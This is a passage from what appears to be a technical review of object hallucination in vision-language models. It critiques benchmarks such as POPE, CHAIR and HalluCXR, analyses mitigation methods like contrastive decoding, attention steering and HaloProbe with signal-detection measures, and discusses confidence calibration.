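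PriorRobust tests only whether a model resists a user's false statement, so a model could do well and still be misled by its own expectation that a kitchen contains a kettle. DO-Bench also can't show whether an error that disappears in a close-up is a representation failure or a utilization failure, because it identifies what changes the answer but doesn't examine the model's internal states.

### Naming an object without claiming it is there

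Caption benchmarks have a further problem in deciding what the caption claims. "A bench for people to sit on" doesn't say that any people are in the picture. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* calls such mentions non-assertive and divides them into four types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | "a bridge for people to cross" |
| Depiction | "a painting of a ship" |
| Negation | "no cars are visible" |
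| Hedge | "possibly a remote control" |

The researchers collected 25,497 object mentions from five models' captions. GPT-4o labeled whether each mention was a claim, and agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time on a sample. CHAIR counted 46 to 54% of the mentions that were not claims as hallucinations, depending on the model, and THRONE counted 48 to 55%. THRONE handled negation well but was worse than CHAIR at recognizing depictions.

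Non-assertive mentions make up about 2% of the objects CHAIR counts as hallucinated in LLaVA-1.5's captions, but 28 to 37% in the four newer models' captions. The newer models invent fewer objects and use more non-assertive language, so a larger share of their apparent errors are not false claims.

A developer could therefore improve a model's score by training it to stop writing "possibly", which would make its reports less honest. If hedged claims were left out of the score, a model could attach "possibly" to every guess without penalty. It is better to count hedged claims separately, as free-response ROC analysis does with low-confidence marks.

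Detectors that flag hallucinations as a model writes make the same mistake. The study set twelve of them to flag 10% of true claims, and they also flagged 14 to 80% of non-assertive mentions. For LLaVA-1.5, about 100 training examples reduced the share of non-assertive mentions flagged to 4 to 6% for the five trainable detectors that score individual mentions. The newer models needed five to ten times as many of these examples per hallucination, and the detectors then caught fewer real hallucinations. One detector caught 51% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucinations, down from 64%.

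### One set of X-rays, many hallucination rates

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested six models on 856 chest X-rays and report that 62 to 82% of outputs contained a hallucination. They count omissions, which make up 30% of the individual errors, as hallucinations. They asked each model to describe all findings, to suggest possible diagnoses, and to say whether one particular finding was present, and the rate depends heavily on which of these they asked.

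| Model | Describe findings | Suggest diagnoses | Yes or no | Balanced accuracy, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 96.5% | 29.8% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 97.2% | 20.8% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 98.8% | 20.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% | 98.8% | 65.0% | 54.8% |

The first three columns of figures are hallucination rates. The last column is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, and guessing would score 50% on this average.

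Gemini and LLaVA-NeXT answered yes to nearly all the yes-or-no questions. Yes was correct 79% of the time, so always saying yes gives an error rate of only 21%, which makes these two models seem to hallucinate least. GPT-5.1 made more errors on this set but was much better at telling X-rays with the finding from those without it.

The choice of judge also affects the measured rate. LLaVA-NeXT's severe hallucination rate (74.7%) was higher than its overall rate (67.1%) because a keyword program calculated the overall rate, while a language model, Gemini, judged severity and found errors that the program had missed.

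The language-model judge's reliability is doubtful. Human annotators found hallucinations in 172 of 210 outputs, but the judge also flagged 34 of the 38 outputs they found clean. Wang and Li report an $F_1$ of 0.907 for the judge, but flagging every output would have scored 0.901. The keyword program agreed with people much better (a kappa of 0.87), although it covers only 12 kinds of finding and can't judge reasoning.

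### How the benchmarks compare with reader studies

Studies of radiologists try to establish the truth independently of the radiologists' readings, for example with a biopsy or a CT scan. RePOPE comes fairly close to this standard for everyday photographs, where two careful people can settle most questions by looking. HalluCXR takes its labels from radiologists' reports. If a model correctly describes something that the radiologist missed or didn't think worth mentioning, the benchmark can count it as a fabrication.

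Benchmark designers also choose prevalence for convenience. In POPE, 50% of the objects asked about are present, while *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) adds a test with one present object for every three absent ones. A model with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would have an $F_1$ of 93% on the first and 84% on the second. In HalluCXR, Gemini had a lower overall error rate than Qwen2-VL, but a much higher one on normal X-rays (89% against 43%). Only 18% of the X-rays were normal. Qwen2-VL would have had the lower overall error rate if more than about a third had been normal.

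*Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows how prevalence can also distort comparisons within a benchmark. It asks models to accept or reject statements about cancer scans in four steps, covering anatomy, lesions, their features and the diagnosis. About 71% of the anatomy statements are false, compared with half of those about features and diagnoses. A model that rejects everything would therefore seem better at anatomy than at diagnosis. The anatomy step also supplies 97% of the statements, so it would dominate any pooled score.

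Checking a response in separate steps helps locate its errors, which POPE does not do. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, check each phrase of a medical response against the image to show which claims are wrong, but their definition of hallucination excludes omissions. To account for omissions, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports both CHAIR and the share of objects in the image that the response mentions.

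Most of these tests don't use confidence, so they can't show how a model would perform with a stricter or looser confidence threshold. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number may not solve this. In HalluCXR, Qwen2-VL claimed 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, so those responses can't be ranked by stated confidence.

Severity receives even less attention. CHAIR counts an invented fork the same as an invented pedestrian. HalluCXR does rate errors from 1 (minor) to 3 (dangerous). Its judge came within one level of the human rating 97% of the time, but a judge that always answered 2 would be within one level every time.

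Reader studies sample both readers and cases, while benchmark papers often report one run with one prompt. HallusionBench averages three runs of the language model that grades the answers, which doesn't show how much the tested model's own answers vary. The choice of images also adds uncertainty. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) calculates CHAIR on 500 randomly chosen photographs, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way if the true $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ is 30%.

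### The case for simple benchmarks

Defenders of these tests can fairly reply that a full reader study for every new model would be too expensive. POPE needs no human or language model to grade answers, and Li and colleagues showed that software can label the objects in new photographs. With those labels, InstructBLIP still came first among the three models they retested, but in the adversarial version MiniGPT-4's $F_1$ fell below that of LLaVA, which answered yes to almost every question. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) adds that yes-or-no answers are easy to interpret and let researchers check whether a model contradicts itself.

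The simplest tests can also expose a bad model, such as one that answered yes to every question. But a test that finds such failures well may still be unable to rank models that no longer have them.

The argument from comparability is weaker. POPE's questions have stayed the same since 2023, which helps comparison but also lets developers train for them. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model on about 160,000 similar questions and interpreted its higher accuracy as a sign of fewer hallucinations. Some of the gain may reflect practice with the format, although accuracy also rose when the training used a different task. CHAIR scores are even harder to compare because papers set different limits on caption length. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allows up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), while *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*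 allows up to 128.

### What a benchmark should publish

Most of the problems above don't require a new benchmark. A test of object hallucination should publish at least these numbers:

- **For yes-or-no questions:** hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, separately for each type of absent object. Anyone can then calculate $d'$, $c$ and the accuracy at another prevalence.
- **For free text:** the share of present objects mentioned and the number of false claims per image, with firm and hedged claims counted separately.
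- **For the labels:** the share that a second check found wrong or ambiguous.
- **For reliability:** the range of results across several reasonable prompts and repeated runs, a margin of error for the choice of images, and the score with the images removed.

A medical benchmark should also report dangerous misses and dangerous false alarms separately, because missing a collapsed lung causes different harms from reporting one that isn't there.

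## What mitigation methods change

A model's hallucination score can fall because its encoder captures evidence it used to lose, or because the model makes better use of evidence it already encoded. The score can also fall merely because the model answers yes less often, names fewer objects or writes shorter captions. Both improvements in handling evidence raise sensitivity ($d'$), while a stronger bias toward answering no changes only the response criterion.

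A change of criterion can look like a large improvement. On a test where half the objects are present, a model with a hit rate of 0.97 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40 has an accuracy of 0.785. Its $d'$ is about 2.13 and its criterion is −0.81, so it says yes far too readily. Adding a constant to its score for "no" on every question can bring the criterion to zero. This lowers the hit rate to 0.857 and the false-alarm rate to 0.143, which raises accuracy by about seven points to 0.857. The model is no better at telling present objects from absent ones, and it now misses 14% of the present objects instead of 3%.

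### Contrastive decoding

Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), a method from 2023, now serves mainly as a baseline for newer ones. It needs no training. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the real image $v$ and once with a noisy copy $v'$. VCD then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{new}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\, z(y \mid v, q) - \alpha\, z(y \mid v', q).$$

Here $z$ is the model's score for token $y$, $q$ is the question and the text so far, and $\alpha$ is usually 1. The noise is meant to leave the model with little except its language prior, so subtracting the second score should cancel the prior.

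Suppose the question is whether a kitchen contains a kettle. With the clear picture, "yes" outscores "no" by 0.5. With the noisy picture, "yes" leads by 1.5, because kitchens usually have kettles. Doubling the first lead and subtracting the second gives 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the answer changes to "no". This works only if noise makes the model lean toward "yes".

Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD), a variant, creates the distortion by adding a misleading instruction to the prompt. Another variant, Self-Introspective Decoding (SID), does so by keeping only the visual tokens that received the least attention. Like the original method, both variants apply a plausibility constraint, which rules out any token whose probability is below a set fraction (usually a tenth) of the top token's.

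### "The Mirage of Performance Gains"

The central criticism comes from *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), which found that noise made LLaVA-1.5-7B lean toward "no". On POPE's random version, "yes" answers fell from 39.2% with clear images to 28.2% with noisy ones. Subtracting a score that favors "no" pushes the final answer toward "yes". If the noisy kitchen favors "no" by 2, a correct "no" with a lead of 0.5 becomes a false "yes" with a lead of 1.

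Whether accuracy improves then depends on whether the model already leaned toward yes or no. The table compares VCD with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Yin and colleagues report accuracy and the share of yes answers. The other columns can be calculated from these two figures because half the objects asked about are present. GQA is a second collection of photographs.

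| Test | Decoding | Accuracy | Yes answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% | 1.77 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% | 1.74 |

On COCO, accuracy rose even though false alarms, the errors VCD is meant to prevent, nearly quadrupled. The model had answered yes too rarely, and answering yes more often added more hits than false alarms. On GQA, the model was already biased toward yes, so the same change lowered accuracy. The fall in $d'$ on COCO may only reflect evidence distributions of unequal width, but $d'$ did not rise on either test.

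Yin and colleagues then built two sham methods that have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other answers yes whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close, which moves the threshold. They scored 87.6% and 89.6% on the random COCO questions, compared with 88.6% for VCD.

The second part of the criticism concerns sampling, in which the model picks its next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. When asked about a cell phone that wasn't there, LLaVA gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The plausibility constraint rules out "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so sampling behaves like greedy decoding. Across three models on GQA, the constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, while full VCD raised it by 1.3 to 2.8.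 Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the constraint, but in their figures its share ranges from about half to about nine tenths, depending on the model and test.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how far VCD moved LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer on every POPE question about COCO photographs that the model had answered with yes. A useful correction would push false yeses toward "no" more than true ones. VCD's shift separated the two groups with a score of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, and it pushed 96.5% of the false yeses further toward "yes". Shifting the answers to all 9,000 questions by one constant gave an accuracy of 86.9%, better than greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods. They chose the best constant after seeing the results, which slightly inflates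 its accuracy, but a constant contains no information about any image.

The shifts from ICD and SID separated the groups somewhat, with scores of 0.64 and 0.69. However, SID pushed both groups toward "yes", and ICD's shifts were too small to change most answers.

In captioning, greedy decoding beat contrastive decoding on all three models that Bendre and colleagues tested, including the newer Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Qwen2.5-VL-7B included a false object in 31.2% of captions under ordinary sampling, 28.8% under visual contrastive decoding (VCD), 23.5% under sampling with only VCD's plausibility constraint, and 22.8% under greedy decoding.

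### Contrary results

Some papers report that contrastive decoding raises the hit rate and lowers the false-alarm rate, which a threshold shift can't do. In *ONLY* (2025), VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's recall on the random COCO questions from 85.0% to 88.2% and its precision (the share of yes answers that are right) from 81.9% to 86.1%. Those figures imply a rise in $d'$ from 1.92 to 2.26.

The baseline likely explains the gain in $d'$. Its accuracy was 83.1%, four points below what Yin and colleagues measured with greedy decoding, so it probably used sampling. Sampling adds noise to the answers and lowers $d'$, and a method that removes this noise raises $d'$ again. Greedy decoding reached a $d'$ of 2.75 without contrastive decoding.

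*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports a much larger gain, up to 23 points of $F_1$ on POPE. Its method adds a detector trained on labeled examples of hallucination, so the gain may come from the detector rather than the contrast. The baseline for the 23-point gain scored about 70%, little more than a model would score by always answering yes, so a better threshold could have raised it a lot.

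The way a program reads a model's answer can affect the score more than a mitigation method does. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) found that a common shortcut compares the model's scores for lowercase "yes" and "no", although LLaVA-1.5 writes "Yes" and "No". The choice between lowercase and capitalized tokens moved the adversarial score by 6.13 points, more than the gain reported in five of the six papers they surveyed. None of the six states which tokens it used. Jayakumar and Thilak also tried nine corrections of their own, and none beat the unmodified model.

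### Attention steering

At each step, every attention head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the earlier positions in the sequence. Attention steering gives more of this weight to the visual tokens, or amplifies heads that seem to carry visual information and silences heads that seem to promote hallucination. *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) doubles the output of the visual heads and sets the output of the hallucination heads to zero. It raised $F_1$ by at least 2.1 points on POPE and by 2.6 points for objects in captions, while VCD lowered the caption score by 1.4 points. *CAI* (2025) reports average accuracy gains of 3.7 to 6.1 points on three older models. A threshold shift could produce gains of this size, so they show better use of the image only if hits rise and false alarms fall.

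The usual argument for steering is that models attend less to the image when they name invented objects than when they name real ones. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference can be an artifact of word position, because attention to the image declines over a caption and invented objects tend to come late. Suppose image attention for real objects is 30% early in a caption and 10% late, while for invented objects it is 32% and 12%. If 80% of the real objects but only 30% of the invented ones come early, average attention is 26% for real objects and 18% for invented ones, even though it is lower for real objects at both positions. In 5,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5, image attention was at least as high for invented objects as for real ones at most positions.

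Steering can also damage the text. In 500 captions, it raised the share of repeated word pairs from 9.4% to 15.4% and doubled the length of the longest repeated passage. One caption kept repeating "rice and rice pilaf".

The best evidence for steering comes from Veikherman and colleagues, who increased attention to a marked object. This corrected errors twice as often where a probe had found the right evidence as where it hadn't. A general bias toward one answer wouldn't explain this result, because the answers were colors, materials and shapes.

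A related approach edits the hidden states directly. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried this in early layers with recolored objects. The best setting improved agreement with the picture by 3.8%, and some settings reduced it.

### What captions lose

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these methods on three 7-billion-parameter models and recorded omissions as well as hallucinations. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 on 500 COCO photographs.

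| Method | What it changes | Captions with a false object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Nothing | 46.6% | 79.6% |
| VCD | Contrast | 53.8% | 80.0% |
| M3ID | Contrast | 56.2% | 82.2% |
| AGLA | Attention | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| CAAC | Attention | 38.2% | 74.4% |
| AFTER | Hidden states | 39.6% | 76.5% |
| CEI | Hidden states | 31.0% | 68.6% |

With the three methods that reduced hallucination, models also left out more real objects. For example, InstructBLIP with CEI mentioned 69.2% of the real objects instead of 75.7%, even though its captions were as long as before.

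We can estimate the trade-off by combining these figures with the share of mentions that were false, assuming that a caption mentions each object once. For every 100 real objects in the photographs, LLaVA-1.5 originally named about 80 and invented about 14. With CEI, it named about 69 and invented about 7. Dropping mentions at random would have removed only two invented objects for the same loss of 11 real ones, so CEI distinguishes between real and invented objects. A stricter threshold for mentioning objects would too, because invented objects usually have weaker evidence. To show better sensitivity, a method would have to outperform the original model with its least probable objects removed, and Fazli and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

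On AMBER, AFTER raised the share of visible objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned from 48.7% to 51.4%, and slightly lowered the share of its responses that contained a hallucination, from 31.3% to 30.3%. The paper that reports these figures nevertheless concludes that no method reduced hallucination while mentioning more objects.

The same study also used MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions that require the image. On the fine-grained perception questions, only two of 18 combinations of model and method gained more than a point. This is weak evidence that the methods don't improve perception, because the original models scored 27 to 32% on those questions and guessing gives 25%.

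Reducing hallucination may not have to lower recall. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models through Aligning Attention Distribution* (2025) offers two settings for steering. The stricter one produces the least hallucination but slightly lowers recall, while the other captures more detail and still keeps hallucination low. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that early errors lead to later ones. When the researchers removed invented objects from a caption's second sentence, later sentences contained fewer invented objects and more real ones. Catching the first error could therefore both reduce hallucination and improve recall.

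### Preference training on corrected descriptions

Preference training changes the model itself. Developers collect pairs of descriptions of the same image, one better ($y^+$) and one worse ($y^-$), and train the model to favor the better one. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO) from 2023, minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(k\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

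where $x$ is the image and prompt, $p$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is a frozen copy from before training, $k$ sets the strength and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better description becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Nothing in the formula identifies why a description is better, so the model can learn any difference between the two sets.

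In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) trained only 32 attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B that they had linked to hallucination. The training data paired human COCO captions with the model's own captions that contained invented objects. While the model wrote, they also lowered the score of every object word whenever those heads gave little attention to the image. The share of captions with a false object fell from 37.0% to 23.0%. But the human captions were shorter as well as more accurate, and the model's average caption shrank from 61 words to 30. The share of real objects it mentioned also fell, from 78% to 70%.

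Much of the improvement seems to come from shorter captions. When captions were limited to 128 tokens, 17.9% of the untrained model's object mentions were false. Cutting its captions off at 64 tokens reduced this to 10.7%, not far above the trained model's 9.1% at the same limit.

Sandhu and colleagues also trained 32 randomly chosen heads from the same layers, which had no effect. The choice of heads therefore mattered, but its exact contribution is unclear. On the 200 images used for this comparison, 10.0% of captions from the model with the selected heads contained a false object. The same kind of training gave a rate of 26.5% on the main 400 images, a difference too large to be due to chance.

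A better training pair would keep length and wording the same and differ only in the corrected error.

### Reinforcement learning with rewards for perception

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For captions, the score can come from a benchmark's measures, as in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026). The share of false mentions should not be the only reward, because a caption that names nothing has no false mentions. That paper therefore also reports how many real objects the captions cover. Rewarding only a low share of false mentions would strongly favor short captions, since InstructBLIP hallucinated about ten times as much in long captions as in short ones.

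Suppose instead that each real object earns one point and each invented object costs $\lambda$ points. If an object is really there with probability $p$, naming it pays on average when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the model should name any object that is more likely than not to be present, and with $\lambda = 4$, only objects it is at least 80% sure of. The penalty therefore sets the criterion, but sensitivity improves only if training also changes which evidence the model picks up or uses.

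Some rewards for perception make improved sensitivity more likely. One example is Qwen's exercises in counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures, where a model can't get the right number by staying silent or habitually saying no. Developers would still need to publish hits and false alarms from before and after such training to show that it improves sensitivity in reports of objects.

### Does longer reasoning draw attention away from the image?

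Rewards for correct final answers have also taught models to reason at length, and this might harm perception. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse on all five hallucination benchmarks, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters.

One plausible mechanism is that the image's share of attention shrinks as the text gets longer. If a model with 256 visual tokens and a 50-token question spread its attention evenly, the image would receive 84% of it at first and 11% after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Real attention is far from even, but Zohrabi and colleagues found that attention to the image declines over the course of ordinary captions. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean the model uses less information from the image, because it may already have written down what it needs.

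The comparison also can't establish that length is the cause. The reasoning models gave longer answers, but they also had extra training, which may have weakened their perception. A cleaner experiment would vary the length of reasoning within one model.

In two studies of newer models, longer reasoning did not appear to reduce accuracy. When Datta and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort on difficult scans, its score barely changed. In Wick's search for a tilted bar, GPT-5.5 reasoned at much greater length than Claude Opus 4.8 and was far more accurate, though the gap may have other causes because these are different models. Neither study measured attention, so they don't show whether longer reasoning made the models attend less to the image.

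### HaloProbe: separating the prior from the evidence

HaloProbe, the method that Zohrabi and colleagues propose, leaves the model alone and estimates whether each object it names is real. It keeps two kinds of information apart. A prior, $g$, gives the probability that an object is real based only on how far into the caption it appears and how often the caption mentions it. This is narrower than a language prior, since it ignores what the object is. A second estimate, $f$, adds the model's internal signals, including the attention of each head and the confidence of its word choices. The researchers train $f$ on data in which real and invented objects are equally common at each position, so that it can't succeed by learning that late objects are often false. The combined probability is

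$$p(\text{real}) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}.$$

This multiplies odds in the same way an ideal reader would for a blurred traffic light. If the internal signals are slightly unfavorable, with $f = 0.4$, the result is 0.86 for an object named early ($g = 0.9$) and 0.50 for one named late ($g = 0.6$).

On LLaVA-1.5, HaloProbe scored 0.935 at ranking real objects above invented ones, where 0.5 is chance. Position and repetition alone reached 0.82, so a detector can score well without using any visual evidence. The internal signals alone reached 0.92. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports scores above 0.94 on POPE for a detector based on individual heads. Individual attention heads are therefore informative, although their average is misleading.

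Zohrabi and colleagues correct captions by marking suspect objects and having GPT-5 delete them. In a second method, the model writes five continuations at a time and HaloProbe keeps the best. In the table below, the first row for each model shows results for greedy decoding, and the second adds deletion. $F_1$ balances the share of mentioned objects that are real against the share of real objects that are mentioned.

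| Model | Captions with a false object | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% | 75.1% |
| with deletion | 17.6% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8% | 74.6% |
| with deletion | 12.2% | 74.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% | 74.5% |
| with deletion | 16.6% | 75.7% |

For LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, the best of five earlier methods left a false object in 25.0% of captions, but most of the figures for these methods come from their own papers, which used other random samples of COCO. For the two newer models, Zohrabi and colleagues compare HaloProbe only with ordinary decoding. Since $F_1$ did not change, the captions must have left out more real objects as they invented fewer false ones. For LLaVA-1.5, the figures imply that the share of real objects mentioned dropped from about 67% to 62%.

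### Which methods improve sensitivity

POPE results allow a more direct answer when a paper gives enough detail to recover hits and false alarms. The table shows these for LLaVA-1.5. HA-DPO is an older form of preference training, and ViHallu is a fine-tuning method that uses visual variations of images. *See Different, Think Better* (2025) introduced ViHallu and supplies the figures for both methods, which are approximate because the paper averages over POPE's versions.

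| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | 83% → 88% | 10% → 15% | 2.24 → 2.23 |
| ViHallu | 83% → 85% | 10% → 10% | 2.24 → 2.35 |
| HaloProbe, COCO | 79% → 88% | 5% → 7% | 2.44 → 2.68 |
| HaloProbe, GQA | 86% → 90% | 16% → 12% | 2.08 → 2.46 |

HA-DPO raised both accuracy and $F_1$, but only by making the model say yes more often. ViHallu's gain is small, and on the newer Qwen2-VL it was almost zero (89.09% to 89.13% accuracy). HaloProbe has the strongest evidence of better sensitivity. On GQA it produced more hits and fewer false alarms, which a change of threshold alone cannot do. HaloProbe did not change LLaVA-1.5 itself, so the improvement belongs to the model and a trained classifier combined. The classifier takes the model's internal states as input, so the improvement comes from better use of evidence the model had already encoded rather than from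 better perception.

Some evidence, mainly from the test with marked objects, suggests that attention steering helps models use visual information better. Zhang's experiment with matching object parts showed that targeted retraining can achieve the same without marking anything. Apart from small gains, preference training methods have so far been shown only to change response criterion or length. There is no good evidence that contrastive decoding improves sensitivity over greedy decoding.

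Improving a model's sight would require changing the encoder or its input. *SHIELD* (2025) tries this by correcting biases and weaknesses in LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder. On MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the model's color score rose from 151 to 183 and its position score from 114 to 148. On POPE with GQA photographs, accuracy rose by 3.6 points but $F_1$ by only 2.0, which suggests that the model also became more reluctant to say yes. SHIELD may improve sight, and probing the encoder's output before and after the correction would test this.

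## Stating uncertainty and declining to answer

Even a model that fully uses its visual evidence will receive questions that the evidence doesn't settle. It can then hedge, by giving an answer marked as uncertain, or abstain, by declining to answer. Neither response is necessarily honest, because a model can hedge every answer or decline every question without using the image.

### Four reasons to hedge or decline

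| Reason | Question | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| The image is unclear | What brand name is on the spice jar near the stove? | "There is a label, but it's too far away to read." |
| The fact isn't visible | Why have the elephants gathered by the water? | "The picture doesn't show why. They may have come to drink." |
| The question assumes something false | Is the man in the "SHIW" T-shirt wearing thin-framed glasses? | "Yes, but the shirt reads 'SHOW'." |
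| The model lacks the knowledge | Who designed this bridge? | "I can see the bridge clearly, but I don't know who designed it." |

The jar and the T-shirt come from Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, and the elephants from *MoHoBench*.

Saying only "I don't know" would hide the differences between these cases. A closer photograph would make the brand name clear, but no photograph of the bridge will show who designed it. The model doesn't need to abstain on the T-shirt question, because it can correct the mistake and then answer.

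Many questions mix parts a model can answer with parts it can't. When Kim and colleagues asked one model for a jar's shape and brand, the model correctly reported that the brand was illegible but left out the shape.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

With an open model, researchers can read confidence from the probabilities of the words in its answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to an input $x$, the average is

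$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Using the probability a model assigns to its answer as a measure of confidence takes almost no extra compute, but it mixes uncertainty about the image with uncertainty about wording. A model that splits probability between "sofa" and "couch" gives each word a modest probability even if it is certain what the object is.

The simplest alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This also works with closed models, but the percentage is itself generated text and may have little connection with the model's other signals of confidence.

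Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for one author's birthday and got three different dates, a clear sign that it was guessing. Grouping answers by meaning keeps "sofa" and "couch" from counting as disagreement. However, repeated sampling multiplies the compute needed, and a strong language prior can lead a model to give the same wrong answer every time.

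The fourth approach uses the model's internal signals. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, measure how much attention a model pays to its own earlier words when it names an object. If $A_h(k,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to position $j$ while processing the object word at position $k$, their Prelim Attention Score is

$$\mathrm{PAS}(k) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{caption so far}} A_h(k,j),$$

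where $H$ is the number of heads in the model's first layer. A high score suggests that the object came from the text and not the picture. Across three older models and two image collections, the score separated invented objects from real ones with an average of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for token probabilities (0.5 is chance).

Part of that advantage may come from word position, because a sum over the words already written tends to grow as the caption gets longer, and invented objects tend to appear late in it. Zohrabi and colleagues reached 0.82 on LLaVA-1.5 using only position and repetition, close to the Prelim Attention Score's 0.84 on the same model.

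Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, combine two signals. Visual evidence measures whether the object fits the context and whether the logit lens finds that particular object in the visual tokens. Visual reliance compares support from the image, $S_{\text{img}}$, with support from the words already written, $S_{\text{text}}$:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{S_{\text{img}}}{S_{\text{img}} + S_{\text{text}}}.$$

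In one bathroom photograph, a model reported a toothbrush that wasn't there. A toothbrush suited the scene, but the model relied little on the image when it named one. In a skateboarding photograph, a model reported a ski that wasn't there. It relied heavily on the image because of the poles and body posture, but the visual tokens contained little evidence of a ski. On COCO photographs, VisER scored 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.83 for InternVL3, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 for the Prelim Attention Score.

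Small score differences between such papers mean little, because the token-probability baseline for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO scored 0.57 in one of these two papers and 0.70 in the other. Both detectors also only rank objects, so developers need examples with known answers to turn a rank into a probability.

### How to score confidence

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about street photographs and get 80 right. Model A states 80% confidence every time. Model B states 95% for 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% for the other 20, of which 4 are right.

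Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. Both models score zero, the best possible score, even though A's confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

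The Brier score is the average of $(c - y)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$, which is lowest when $c = p$. Exaggerating or understating confidence therefore makes a model's expected score worse.

A model can be set to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

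| Model | ECE | Brier score | Ranks right above wrong | Risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 20% |
| B | 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 5% |

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns against interpreting risk estimates when a model accepts fewer than 50 questions, because they are too noisy.

*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies the same idea to single claims in image descriptions. A program splits the description into claims, scores each one against the image and keeps those that score above a threshold. Developers choose the threshold using labeled examples so that an upper estimate of the error rate stays below a target. The guarantee holds only if new images resemble the labeled ones.

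### What stated confidence is worth

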